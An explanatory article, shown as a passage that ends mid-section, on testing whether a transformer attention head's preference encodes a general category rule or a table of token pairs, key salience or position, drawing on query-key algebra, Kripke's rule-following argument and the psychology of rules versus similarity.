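# Testing whether an attention pattern encodes a general rule

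## Attention scores and the ways a preference can be learned

The transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, built it around attention, an operation that lets a model draw on other words of a text while it processes one of them. Components called attention heads perform this operation. A model has many heads, each with its own learned weights, and a researcher can print out how much attention a head gives from each word of a text to every other. Researchers studying how language models work internally often start from these printouts, and can easily overestimate how well they understand a head after looking at only a few.

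Suppose a head receives "x 3 7 +", an expression in postfix notation, where the operator comes after its numbers. The "+" is the query token, the one attending, and the tokens it can attend to are key tokens. The head gives 46% of its attention to "3" and 46% to "7". It could have learned a category rule, a preference that depends on what kinds of token the query and key are. The rule "operators attend to numbers" would cover every operator and every number. But the head would show exactly the same percentages if it had learned a pair table, a set of independent links between particular tokens, with one link from "+" to "3" and another from "+" to "7". The head might also prefer certain tokens regardless of the query, or certain positions in the sequence.

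If we know that the head follows the rule, we can predict where "÷" will attend when it comes after "4096" without running that text. Knowing only that the head holds a table doesn't let us predict attention for a pair nobody has checked, because whether the table links the two tokens depends on what the training text happened to contain.

### From tokens to attention weights

A language model first splits text into tokens (words, pieces of words, digits, symbols) and looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each one, called its embedding. In the original transformer, this vector had 512 entries. The vector then passes through a series of layers, each of which adds its result to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. Attention heads read from it and write back into it. In the first layer, the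 vector at "+" holds little beyond the embedding and some information about position. In later layers, it may also hold information about the surrounding text that earlier layers have added.

To decide where to look, a head multiplies each token's vector by two learned matrices. The matrix W_Q produces a query vector q and the matrix W_K produces a key vector k. The query of one token and the key of another give an attention score:

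score = q·k / √d

Here q·k is the dot product, which is the sum of the products of matching entries, and d is the number of entries in q. The division keeps scores in a reasonable range as d grows. If the entries of q and k are independent, with mean zero and variance one, q·k has variance d, so without the division, vectors with more entries would tend to produce scores of larger magnitude. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that very large scores leave almost no signal for training to learn from.

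The softmax function then turns the scores for one query into attention weights, which are positive and sum to 1:

weight of key j = e^(score of j) / (sum of e^(score) over all keys)

In a made-up head with d = 4, "+" has the query (2, 2, 0, 0). In a model that generates text from left to right, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so there are four keys.

| Key token | Key vector | q·k | Score | e^score | Weight |
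|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.7 | 6% |
| 3 | (3, 0, 0, 0) | 6 | 3 | 20.1 | 46% |
| 7 | (0, 3, 0, 0) | 6 | 3 | 20.1 | 46% |
| + | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 2% |

### Where a head looks and what it copies

The attention weights determine which tokens a head takes information from, and a second pair of matrices, W_V and W_O, determines what that information is. W_V turns each token's vector into a value vector, the head averages these values using the attention weights, and W_O writes the result into the residual stream at the query token. Elhage and colleagues treat the two halves as separate circuits, query-key and value-output, and justify this with a thought experiment in which a model is run once to record its attention weights, then run again with those weights frozen. If the model is built only from attention, the second run's output is a linear function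 of the tokens.

One odd effect of the separation is that, in the one-layer models studied, a head that makes "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must also make "keep … in bay" more likely. One half of the head links "in" and "at" back to "keep", the other links "keep" forward to "mind" and "bay", and no parameter depends on all three words at once.

Mahajne and Moldwin (2026), in *Fully Interpretable Minimal Transformers*, built something very close to the running example. Their transformer has one head, two-entry vectors, and a vocabulary of twelve tokens (the numbers 0 to 10 and "+"). They trained it on sequences in which every "+" is followed by the most recent even number. After training, the query-key weights give even numbers higher scores than odd ones, and later tokens higher scores than earlier ones, when the query is "+". The head then passes "+" a near copy of the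 latest even number's value vector, which the rest of the network uses to produce the right answer. Scrambling the value vectors would ruin the answers but leave the attention pattern unchanged. So "operators look for numbers" is a claim about query-key weights, and whether it is true doesn't depend on what the head does with the numbers it attends to.

### Three things called a learned bias

People often describe a head like this one as having a learned bias towards numbers. In the literature, the phrase refers to at least three things, which behave differently.

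One kind of attention bias is a term b added to the score, which becomes q·k/√d + b. *FlashBias* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses "attention bias" in this sense, with examples ranging from distances between image regions to relations between parts of a protein in AlphaFold. It distinguishes this bias from a mask, which adds only zero or minus infinity to the score, to allow a pair or forbid it. In language models the common case is a relative-position bias, which depends on how far apart two tokens are. Google's T5 model learns these terms separately for each head, and the results are quite different. In the T5 encoder plotted in *Attention Alignment and Flexible Positional Embeddings Improve Transformer Length Extrapolation* (2023), one head favours nearby tokens and another ignores them in favour of distant ones. An added term need not be learned. *Train Short, Test Long* (2021) specifies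 that the ALiBi method penalises distance at a rate the designers set for each head before training.

"Bias" can also mean a vector added to the query or the key. Many implementations compute the query as W_Q x + b_Q and the key as W_K x + b_K, where x is the token's vector and b_Q and b_K are the same for every token.

A preference can also be learned in W_Q and W_K themselves, with no parameter of its own. The head that Mahajne and Moldwin trained has no added term and no bias vectors in its queries and keys, so its preference for even numbers comes entirely from two small matrices and the embeddings they act on. Large models have such preferences too. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, found parts of the query-key space of language models that correspond to semantic categories, with high scores where the features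 of a query and a key align. Position can be encoded this way too. O'Desky (2026), in *On attention heads and bilinear forms*, compares the standard designs and shows that rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their place in the text, puts all of its positional information into the interaction between query and key.

The distinction between the last two meanings is partly a matter of notation. Elhage and colleagues point out that one can fold any bias vector into the weights by giving the residual stream an extra entry that always equals one. A model without bias vectors can therefore still behave as if it had them.

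### What cancels in the softmax

Adding the same number c to every score in the table above multiplies each e^score, and therefore the sum in the denominator, by e^c, so the weights stay at 6, 46, 46 and 2%. The weights depend only on the differences between the scores for one query.

This has a slightly confusing consequence for bias vectors. Cordonnier, Loukas and Jaggi (2020), in *Multi-Head Attention*, write out the product of a query and a key that both have one. With q and k standing for the parts before the biases:

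(q + b_Q)·(k + b_K) = q·k + b_Q·k + q·b_K + b_Q·b_K

The last two terms do not involve k, so they are the same for every key and cancel in the softmax. The key bias therefore cannot make a head favour any key. The query bias can make a head favour certain keys because b_Q·k varies from key to key, and these keys are the same for every query because b_Q·k does not involve q. A preference for certain key tokens regardless of the query token is called key salience.

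Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür (2023), in *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention*, tried this on trained models. When they replaced all the key biases of a RoBERTa model with random numbers between −5 and 5, its accuracy on a sentiment task stayed at 96.44%. Doing the same to the query biases lowered it to 70.07%.

In the running example, suppose W_Q contributed nothing and the head had a query bias of (2, 2, 0, 0). The row for "+" would be identical to the one in the table, but a comma in the place of "+" would also give "3" and "7" the same high scores, so the scores would not depend on the query being an operator. Real models contain preferences of this kind. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) traces the heavy attention that GPT-2-style models give to the first position partly to a learned query bias. For image models, *Exploiting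 Biases in Attention for Transformers* (Herr, Spadaro and Tartaglione, 2026) reports that the attention maps of deep layers shrink to a few vertical lines, each marking a key token that almost every query favours.

Two designs in current use weaken the cancellation argument. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models have a learned sink, an extra entry in the softmax that takes up attention without belonging to any token. In the notation of *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026), it adds a term e^s to the denominator. *Heads of Security* (2026) shows that adding a constant to every token's score but not to the sink's moves attention between the tokens and the sink, while the proportions among the tokens stay the same. Rotary encoding is a more serious exception because it rotates the key bias along with the key, so the bias's contribution varies with position. *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language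 Models Trained on Synthetic Spatial-Relation Data* (2026) derives the leftover term, which depends on the positions of the keys but not on which tokens occupy them.

The cancellation also makes raw scores hard to compare across query tokens. The same score of 3 can lead to very different weights for two different query tokens, and Elhage and colleagues see no clearly right way to put different queries on a common scale.

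### What the parameter is indexed by

You can sometimes tell whether an added term encodes a rule or a list without running anything, by checking what its parameter is indexed by. The simplest case is a bias based on distance, and *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts two ways to store one. The naive way keeps one number for each exact distance, so training on short texts never updates the numbers for long distances. T5 instead sorts distances into buckets and keeps one number per bucket. According to *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders* (2026), each head has 32 buckets, which are narrow for close tokens and wider further out, with a single bucket for everything beyond 128. Two tokens 5,000 places apart therefore get the same bias as two tokens 200 apart, even if no training text was 5,000 tokens long.

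Kinds of token work the same way. *Heads of Security*, which concerns defences against hostile instructions hidden in a model's input, assigns every token to a channel and adds to each score a learned quantity that depends on the channels of the query and the key. A designer could similarly add a parameter b[operator, number]. It would apply to "÷" attending to "4096" by construction, since the model would have no separate parameter for that pair. Parameters for individual pairs of tokens, such as b["+", "3"] and b["+", "7"], are a list by construction, even if training gives them equal values. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would require 2.5 billion such parameters. Herr and colleagues add a term computed from the key token alone, which could make every token attend to numbers but could not restrict the preference to operators.

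The guarantee requires someone to decide beforehand which tokens count as numbers, including whether "seven" does. It also covers only the added term, which the q·k part of the score can outweigh.

Query and key matrices have no such index. For a head in the first layer, Elhage and colleagues multiply the matrices out into a table with an entry for every pair of tokens. This works for any first-layer head, including one that follows a perfect rule, so the table's existence doesn't show whether the head learned a rule or individual pairs. Parameter counts don't help much either. A head in the original transformer has 65,536 parameters in W_Q and W_K together, while its vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens has about 1.4 billion pairs, so the head can't have a free entry for every pair and must share parameters across many of them. But four operators and ten digits make only forty pairs, and the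 parameter count doesn't rule out a head fitting those one at a time.

The made-up head illustrates the difficulty. Its keys for "3" and "7" share no non-zero entry. The query matches "3" through the first entry and "7" through the second, so its attention to them implies nothing about "5". Changing the key of "7" to (3, 0, 0, 0), the same as the key of "3", would leave every attention weight the same. But a large first entry could then mark numbers, and "5" would also attract "+" if its key had that mark.

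Trained matrices can also encode several kinds of preference at once. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained a small model to add numbers and variables. Its first-layer head uses the same pair of matrices to direct attention from "=" to the two operand positions, whatever tokens are there, and to make number tokens attend more to variables as a class. Mahajne and Moldwin trained their model on 2,000 random sequences in which "+" followed each of the six even numbers many times, so six separate links would have worked as well in training as a rule about even numbers. Distinguishing the two requires looking more closely at how the weights arrange the tokens, or testing a pairing that was left out of training.

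## Rival explanations of the pattern and what each predicts

As it stands, the claim that a head follows the rule "operators attend to numbers" is hard to refute. If the head ignores "seven", a defender can reply that "seven" is a word, not a number. If the "/" in a web address attends to nothing in particular, the defender can reply that it isn't an operator there. Both replies are reasonable, but a defender who is allowed to make them after seeing the result can keep the rule whatever the head does.

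### Stating the rule so that it can fail

A testable version of the rule specifies beforehand which tokens count as operators and numbers, and what kind of text it covers. The signs "+", "−", "×" and "÷" are clearly operators, but "=" and "%" are less clear, and a tokenizer may use the same token for a minus sign and for the hyphen in "well-known". It is also unclear whether "VII" or the year in a date counts as a number. In a left-to-right model, the "+" in "3 + 7" can't attend to the "7" after it, so a rule that suits postfix expressions needs different wording for school arithmetic.

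Measuring the strength of the preference takes some care, because attention weights depend on how much other text there is. The made-up head gives "3" 46% of its attention in "x 3 7 +", but with one "3" among thirty copies of "x", the same scores would give it only about 20%. A threshold such as "at least 40%" would count this as a failure, although the head has not changed. The ratio between two tokens' weights is steadier, because "3" gets about 7.4 times the weight of any single "x" in both texts.

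One usable version of the rule would be that, in at least 95% of postfix expressions, when the query is "+", "−", "×" or "÷", every token made only of digits gets at least five times the attention weight of any token that isn't. The thresholds are arbitrary, but they make it possible to show that the head doesn't follow the rule.

### Five explanations of one map

The possible explanations of the attention map for "x 3 7 +" predict different results when the input changes slightly. One can replace the "+" with a comma, replace the "7" with the less familiar "4096" or with a letter ("x 3 y +"), or insert letters to move the numbers farther from the "+" ("x 3 7 y z +").

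Under a category rule, the preference for numbers should disappear when the comma is the query, extend to "4096", stay with the numbers when their positions change, and exclude the letter. A comma with no preference among four tokens would still give each of them 25% of its attention, because the weights must sum to 1.

If the pattern comes from a table of separately linked pairs, those links give no basis for predicting attention to "4096" or to a comma, which may have links of its own. The links don't depend on where the two numbers in a pair appear, so the attention should follow the numbers when they are moved.

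Key salience and the category rule predict the same behaviour in every case except the comma. Under key salience, the comma should attend to "3" and "7" just as "+" does, so a researcher who prints attention only for operators can't distinguish the two explanations.

A position rule might direct attention to the two positions before the query. In postfix notation, an operator always follows a number or another operator, so these positions often hold numbers. Under this rule, the head should attend to "y" and "z" in the lengthened text, and to "y" when it replaces the "7". It is better not to move the numbers to the start of the text. Ran-Milo and colleagues found that GPT-2-style models attend heavily to the first position, so a number there would receive attention for that reason alone.

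The rule may also be narrower or wider than usually stated. The numbers 3 and 7 are both odd, prime and single-digit, so a preference for any of these kinds of number would produce the same map. The head that Mahajne and Moldwin trained prefers even numbers, and someone who tested it only on 4 and 8 could easily report a preference for numbers in general. Alternatively, the head might attend to any rare token, not only numbers, in which case "+" should also attend to an unusual symbol such as "§".

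| Explanation | Comma replaces "+" | "4096" replaces "7" | Letters push the numbers back | "y" replaces "7" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category rule | No preference for numbers | Attends to "4096" | Follows the numbers | Ignores "y" |
| Pair table | Depends on the comma's links | Depends on a link to "4096" | Follows the numbers | Ignores "y" unless linked |
| Key salience | Still prefers numbers | Attends to "4096" | Follows the numbers | Ignores "y" |
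| Position rule | Same two places | Attends to "4096" | Attends to the letters | Attends to "y" |
| Narrower rule (single digits) | No preference for numbers | Ignores "4096" | Follows the numbers | Ignores "y" |
| Wider rule (any rare token) | No preference for numbers | Attends if "4096" is rare | Follows the numbers if they are rare | Attends if "y" is rare |

The prediction in the salience row depends on numbers in general being salient. If training had made only certain digits salient, "4096" might get no attention. The prediction in the position row depends on the positional pattern holding for every query.

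The pair table is hard to distinguish from the category rule because a large enough table can match the rule's predictions in every column. If "+" attends to "4096", training may have linked those two tokens too. The two explanations predict different results only for a held-out combination, a pair known to be absent from the training data even though each token appeared there with other tokens.

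### Three attention maps and a division sign

A few attention maps can leave rival explanations open. In *Enhancing the Transformer With Explicit Relational Encoding for Math Problem Solving*, Schlag, Smolensky and colleagues (2019) trained a modified transformer on a large collection of mathematics problems, which it read one character at a time. They displayed three attention maps from one head in the last layer of the encoder, the part of the model that reads the problem. In each map, digits attend to "/", so the digits are the queries and the operator is the key, the reverse of the running example. Schlag and colleagues interpret the head as encoding the relation "second-argument-to", which holds between a denominator and its division sign.

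The third map is the most informative. Two numerals in the denominator attend to "/", while −297, a numerator numeral between them, does not. Key salience alone can't explain this, because a "/" that attracted every query would attract the digits of −297 too. The broad rule "digits attend to '/'" fails for the same reason. A fixed distance is also unlikely, since several numerals in different positions attend to "/".

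A pair table is harder to rule out. The queries are single digits, so a table that linked some digits to "/" but not 2, 9 or 7 would produce the same contrast, unless any of those three also appear in the denominator. Swapping the numerator and denominator would test this, because the same digits would switch roles.

The three maps give the least evidence about how broadly the rule applies, because they all involve division. Taken literally, "second-argument-to" would also cover the 3 in "8 − 3", whereas "in a denominator" would not, so a map of a subtraction would have distinguished the two. It is also unclear whether letters in a denominator behave like digits.

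Each head in Schlag and colleagues' model also produces a role vector, meant to represent the relation between the token that attends and what it retrieves. They took the role vectors that one randomly chosen head in the last layer produced on 128 arithmetic problems and sorted them into 20 clusters. Digits in numerators and digits in denominators fell into separate clusters. So the model distinguishes the two roles by its last layer, which makes the proposed reading more plausible. But a separate matrix produces the role vectors, so the clusters don't show that the queries and keys of the displayed head use the distinction. Schlag and colleagues call the analysis initial and describe the head as only partially encoding the relation. Their main result was an improvement in accuracy.

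### Why more examples do not single out one rule

More maps would have answered many of these questions, but no finite number of them fits only one rule. The best-known argument of this kind comes from the philosopher Saul Kripke, whose 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein asks what makes it true that a person means one thing rather than another by a word. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* describes his example of a person who has never added numbers as large as 57 and now answers "68 + 57" with 125. A sceptic suggests that by "+" this person has always meant "quus", a function that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise, which would make 5 the right answer. Every sum the person has done fits both functions, because the past supplied "only a finite number of examples", in the words of a passage that Sider quotes in *Kripke on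 Wittgenstein*.

A quus for attention is easy to construct. The rule "Operators attend to numbers up to 5,000, and to letters when the number is larger" agrees with the category rule on every text with numbers no larger than 5,000. Testing with 6,000 can rule out this version, but not one that switches at 7,000.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kripke's sceptic grants us perfect memory and faultless arithmetic, and asks whether there is any fact about what we meant. That question has less force here, because there is a fact about how a head distributes its attention over any given text, and anyone with the model can compute it. For a head in the first layer, the table of all token pairs lists every score, but in later layers the scores also depend on the surrounding text, and no list covers every text. Kripke's argument still supports a more modest point, that the examples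 already inspected fit many rules that differ on examples not yet inspected.

His remarks on mistakes also apply here. Someone who answers "6 + 5" with 10, "6 + 6" with 11 and "6 + 7" with 12 may be adding with a consistent error or computing a different function correctly, and we can't tell which from the answers alone. Similarly, a head that attends to every digit except 7 could be following a rule about numbers with one exception or a rule about the other nine digits. This is a good reason to decide in advance how many exceptions to allow, and to check whether the exceptions have something in common.

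Trained models behave rather like quus. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, plotted several models' accuracy at addition against the length of the answer. Every model was nearly perfect up to the longest numbers in its training, and its accuracy collapsed beyond them. Barman and colleagues conclude that success on a held-out test doesn't establish a rule, because the test only adds another finite set of cases. They recommend extending the range step by step. For the running example, this would mean trying numbers of one digit, two digits and so on, instead of relying on "4096". A collapse might also come from the tokenizer, which may split a long number into several pieces. The head might then miss the number because no single token represents it.

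One can favour the plain rule over any quus-like rival because it is simpler, and this seems a sound bet. Kripke's sceptic denies that simplicity determines what a word means, but a researcher who wants to predict a head's behaviour is asking an easier question. Still, what is simple in English may not be simple for a network. "Number" is a single word, but training on mostly single digits may not have required a category broader than "digit".

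### Rules and resemblance to known examples

Psychologists faced a similar difficulty when they asked whether people classify things by rules or by comparison with remembered examples. Hahn and Chater (1998), in *Similarity and rules*, distinguish the two by how a new item is matched with stored knowledge. A rule is more abstract than the item, and its condition either holds or doesn't. One such rule is that anything furry that barks is a dog. Comparison by similarity uses stored examples as detailed as the item, and the match is a matter of degree. A person comparing this way would classify a new animal as a dog because the remembered animal it most resembles was a dog.

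Resemblance between tokens could also explain the pattern, and it falls between a category rule and a table of pairs. Suppose training has taught "+" to attend to "2048", and the embedding of "4096" is close to that of "2048". The same matrix turns both embeddings into keys, so their keys will also be close, and "+" will give "4096" a similar score. The head has then generalized beyond its examples without learning a rule for numbers in general. Success on one unfamiliar number is evidence against a table of entirely separate links, but it doesn't show how far the preference extends.

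Experimenters deal with this by testing what Hahn and Chater call critical instances, which satisfy the rule but resemble members of another category. For an attention head, these would be numbers whose embeddings are far from those of the familiar numbers, along with non-numbers whose embeddings are close to them. In experiments with people, both rules and similarity have sometimes affected the results.

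Hahn and Chater doubt that any single measurement can separate rules in general from similarity in general. Infinitely many rules fit any finite set of labelled examples, and nearly everything a rule theory predicts depends on which rule it proposes. Similarity theories are just as flexible, because the theorist has to choose which properties count and how much. Defenders of either view can usually adjust these details to fit a surprising result. It is much easier to compare one fully specified rule with one fully specified measure of similarity. Hahn and Chater expect the general question to be answered only by several kinds of evidence that agree.

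Hahn and Chater also show that evidence against one explanation need not support the other. In one type of experiment, people learn to press a button for longer when they see a larger object. When they are then shown an object larger than any before, they press for longer than they ever have. Copying the most similar remembered case would not produce this, so the result is strong evidence against the similarity explanation. But a tiny neural network with one input and one output would extrapolate in the same way, and by their definition such a network does not match anything to a stored rule.

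### The infant experiments

In a famous 1999 study, Marcus and colleagues looked for a decisive case by testing infants. They reported that seven-month-olds who had listened to syllables in a pattern such as ABA, where the first and last syllables are the same, could recognise the pattern in syllables they had not heard during the exposure. A table of links between particular syllables has no entries for new ones, so they concluded that the infants had learned an abstract rule.

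*Artificial grammar learning by infants* replies that a perceptual explanation is more economical, and its simulations include a neural network that succeeded without a system of algebraic rules. The disagreement is about where the new items overlap with the old ones. A network applies what it has learned to a new syllable through the units that new and old syllables both activate. Even if the sounds share nothing relevant, the network may have learned to represent them in ways that overlap, for instance by registering whether a syllable repeats an earlier one. A defender of rules can answer that a component that detects repetition in any syllable is already a rule, located elsewhere in the network.

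The same dispute could arise over numbers. If "+" attends to "4096" because its embedding shares a component with those of all other numbers, one person may call this overlap and another a rule. In the terms used here, it is a category rule, because the preference depends on something all numbers share. It would be useful to check whether any numbers lack the component and, if so, whether "+" does not attend to them.

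The infant result now looks doubtful. Visser and colleagues (2025), in *ManyBabies 3*, ran a version of the experiment with 839 infants in 30 laboratories. They found no evidence of rule learning and strong statistical evidence against it, although dozens of earlier studies had reported the effect. Much of the argument about the infants' behaviour may have been over something that doesn't reliably occur. Checking whether an attention head's pattern recurs in other texts takes minutes, so it makes sense to do that before arguing about the cause.

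### Comparing named rivals

Nobody can exclude every possible rule, so a researcher has to compare the explanations that people have proposed, using cases where their predictions differ. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, gives a simple example. A network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs may conform to a rule about ears (pointy for cats, floppy for dogs) and equally to a rule about pupils (slitted for cats, round for dogs). A picture of a dog with floppy ears and slitted pupils would distinguish between the two rules, whereas another thousand ordinary pictures would not. The comma and the lengthened expression likewise distinguish between the rival explanations of the head. Writing down the predictions before the test makes it harder to explain away a bad result. If the head does something that none of the explanations predicted, the researcher needs a new one.

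Even then, the outcome identifies only a better description of the behaviour. Budding distinguishes merely conforming to a rule from having an internal structure that the rule describes and that causes the behaviour. Hahn and Chater make a related distinction with the planets, which move as Newton's laws require without using them. They also describe a case where behaviour can't distinguish between explanations. The rule "Call it a builder if it has at least two of long legs, an angular body and spots" gives the same answers as comparison with a typical builder, and a small network can reproduce those answers. Separating explanations like these requires looking at the weights or intervening inside the model.

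More than one of the rival explanations can also be true of the same head. Exoo and colleagues found a single head that combined a preference for positions with a preference for a class of tokens. In such cases, yes-or-no questions about each explanation can mislead. In the made-up head, numbers score 2 points higher than "x" when the query is "+". Suppose 1 point comes from a category rule and 1 from key salience. Replacing the "+" with a comma removes the category part, so the lead falls to 1. If the other scores stay the same, "3" and "7" still get 40% of the attention each, down from 46%. Someone looking at the map would probably conclude that the head attends to numbers regardless of the query, and would miss that half of the preference depended on the operator. The ratio of a number's attention to that of "x" shows the change much more clearly, falling from 7.4 to 2.7.

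Membership can also come in degrees. A head might attend strongly to "7", less to "4096" and only slightly to "seven". This would violate a strict rule about numbers, but it wouldn't make the head a pair table. Hahn and Chater allow partial matching to an abstraction, as when an item needs to have only enough of the typical features of its kind. Attention scores are graded, so one might expect a learned category of numbers to be graded too, rather than strictly defined. Tenenbaum, in *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, goes further and treats rules and similarity as special cases of one statistical way of generalising, which looks like one or the other depending on the situation.

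## Reading the preference from the query and key weights

Multiplying out a head's query and key weights gives a score for every pair of tokens, including pairs that appear in none of the inspected texts. This removes the uncertainty of looking at only a few attention maps. But researchers still have to summarise the scores, and the most natural summary, an average over all operators and all numbers, doesn't distinguish a category rule from its rivals.

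### Three heads with the same average

Three made-up heads each have "+", "×" and "the" as query tokens and "3", "7", "cat" and "of" as key tokens. The first follows the category rule, so an operator query with a number key scores 4 and every other pair scores 1. The second has key salience, so number keys score 4 with every query. The third has a pair table, in which "+" with "3" and "×" with "7" each score 7 and all other pairs score 1.

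| Head | Query | "3" | "7" | "cat" | "of" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category rule | + | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| | × | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| | the | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Key salience | + | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| | × | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| | the | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Pair table | + | 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| | × | 1 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| | the | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The four operator-number scores average 4 in all three heads, so the statement "operators score numbers at 4 and other words at 1, on average" is true of each head, but their attention patterns are very different. Attention weights grow exponentially with scores, so the "+" in the pair-table head gives "3" about 400 times as much weight as "7", while the "+" in the other two heads gives them equal weight.

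The row for "the" distinguishes key salience from the category rule. Under the category rule, all four keys have equal scores in this row, but under key salience, the row shows as strong a preference for numbers as the row for "+".

To detect the pair table, a researcher can hide each operator-number score in turn and estimate it as the average of the other three. With the category rule, the estimate is always 4, which is correct. With the pair table, the estimate is 3 when the true score is 7 and 5 when the true score is 1, so it is always off by 4. The head with key salience also passes this check, so a researcher needs both checks.

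A head can pass both checks and still hold a pair table, if training has made the separate links equally strong. The checks show that the head treats the listed tokens alike, but not that it would treat an unlisted number the same way.

### Row, column and interaction terms

One can do the same comparison more systematically by splitting each score into four parts:

score = overall mean + row term + column term + interaction

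The row term is a query's average score minus the overall mean, and the column term is the same thing for a key. The interaction is what remains of a score after subtracting the overall mean and both terms. In the head with the category rule, the overall mean is 2, the row for "+" averages 2.5, and the column for "3" averages 3. The row term is therefore 0.5 and the column term is 1. The score between "+" and "3" is 4, so their interaction is 4 − 2 − 0.5 − 1 = 0.5.

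| Head | Overall mean | Column term of each number | Interaction of "+" and "3" | Interaction of "+" and "7" | Interaction of "the" and "3" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category rule | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Key salience | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pair table | 2 | 1 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −1 |

The row term cancels in the softmax, so it doesn't affect attention. The column term raises or lowers a key's score equally for every query, as key salience does. Only the interaction can make the preferred key depend on the query. The rule and the pair table have the same mean, row terms and column terms, and differ only in whether the interaction is even across the numbers.

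However, a positive column term doesn't prove key salience. Under the category rule, numbers have a column term of 1 even though "the" has no preference for them, because two of the three queries in the table are operators. Adding seven more ordinary words as queries would lower the column term to 0.3. It makes sense to weight the queries by how often they occur in text, or at least to state which ones the table includes.

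Under the category rule, each interaction in the table is the product of a number for the query and a number for the key. The three queries have the numbers 0.5, 0.5 and −1, and the four keys have 1, 1, −1 and −1. The pair table needs a second product added to this one, to make "+" favour "3" and "×" favour "7". A table's rank is the smallest number of such products that add up to it. A low rank means that many pairs share a few underlying numbers, but keys in the same category can still differ. For example, a head whose keys had the numbers 1 and 0.2 for "3" and "7" would have a rank-one interaction and a strong preference for "3".

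This kind of split is standard in statistics, where it is called two-way analysis of variance. *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (2023) applies a similar split to a model's internal vectors to separate the effect of position from the effect of the surrounding text.

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) applies it to real attention heads in the large language model Chinchilla. These heads help the model answer multiple-choice questions by picking out the letter of the correct answer. If we write each query as the average query plus a deviation, and each key as the average key plus a deviation, their dot product becomes a sum of four products, which correspond to the four parts above. Averaged over 1,024 prompts, with each letter correct in a quarter of them, only the product of the two deviations identified the right letter.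 A general preference for some letters therefore can't explain how these heads pick out the correct one.

### A head small enough to list completely

Mahajne and Moldwin trained a small transformer to output the most recent even number after every "+". It provides about as close to a complete score table as one can get for a trained head. The training sequences consist of random numbers from 0 to 10, with "+" appearing at random 30% of the time. For example, the next token after "4 1 + 4 6 9 5 +" should be 6.

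The model takes up to eight tokens at a time and represents each one by adding a vector for the token to a vector for its position. With 12 tokens and 8 positions, there are 96 possible queries and 96 possible keys. These vectors have just two entries each, so Mahajne and Moldwin could plot them as points on a plane without losing any information.

The categories are already visible in the token embeddings. The six even numbers are spread out at the top of the plane, the five odd numbers sit close together in the middle, and "+" is far from both groups. Mahajne and Moldwin suggest that the even numbers are farther apart because the model has to output a particular one, whereas it never needs to retrieve a particular odd number. The vectors for the eight positions line up in order from first to last. They vary less than the token vectors, so the three groups remain recognisable after the model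 adds the position and token vectors together.

The query and key matrices turn this arrangement into attention. The eight possible queries for "+" form a tight line, well away from the queries for numbers. The keys of even numbers lie close to that line and those of odd numbers lie far from it, so "+" gives even numbers higher scores.

In the example above, the final "+" attends most to the 6. The head's preference for later tokens explains why the 6 gets more attention than the earlier 4s. But the 9 and the 5 come after the 6, so the head's preference for even numbers must outweigh its preference for later tokens over that distance.

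Training lasted 20,000 steps, and the model's general prediction error fell steeply over the first 2,000. But for about 7,500 steps, the model still gave the wrong answer after "+" around 90% of the time, no better than guessing. In this period it learned how common each token is, and the vector for "+" moved away from those for the numbers. The even and odd numbers separated between steps 5,000 and 10,000, while the ladder of positions formed gradually throughout training.

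Every even number follows "+" about equally often in training, so six separate links would probably have formed at about the same time. That the even numbers separated together is therefore only weak evidence that the model learned a single category.

The complete score table shows how strongly this head favours each token in the model's vocabulary when "+" is the query. It can't show whether the preference extends to new numbers, because all eleven numbers appeared in training. The model has no embedding for 12, so the table has no score for it. If someone added a random embedding for 12, whether the head favoured it would depend on the key that embedding produced.

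The label "even numbers" is ours, since the model receives eleven arbitrary symbols and no information about which are divisible by two. If we swapped the names of 3 and 4 throughout the training data, the learning problem would be exactly the same, but we would describe the result as a preference for 0, 2, 3, 6, 8 and 10. In this model, "even numbers" means the six tokens that can follow "+" as the required answer. Training also sets each token's embedding separately, so the row for "+" could have contained almost any set of scores. Testing whether the numbers share something would require retraining the model with some pairs held out.

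The table also can't show a preference shared by operators, because the vocabulary has only one. And Mahajne and Moldwin discuss only the scores for "+", though their supplement has the full 96-by-96 table, where the rows for numbers would show any key salience.

Mahajne and Moldwin analysed one model trained from a single random seed, and acknowledge that other seeds might produce a different geometry. A training run takes 10 to 15 minutes on a laptop, so repeating the analysis with ten seeds would be easy.

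### A fixed bias that the keys learn to match

Silverstein, Kunin and Shyam (2026), in *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training*, in effect studied the column term on its own. They trained GPT-2-style models with 124 million parameters and added a query bias b_Q that training could not change. They mainly wanted to make training more efficient. Rotating all of a head's queries and keys together leaves every score unchanged, and this freedom hinders some training methods. Adding a fixed direction removes the freedom. They drew new bias entries for each batch of training text, with an average of 0.5, and used the average when running the finished model.

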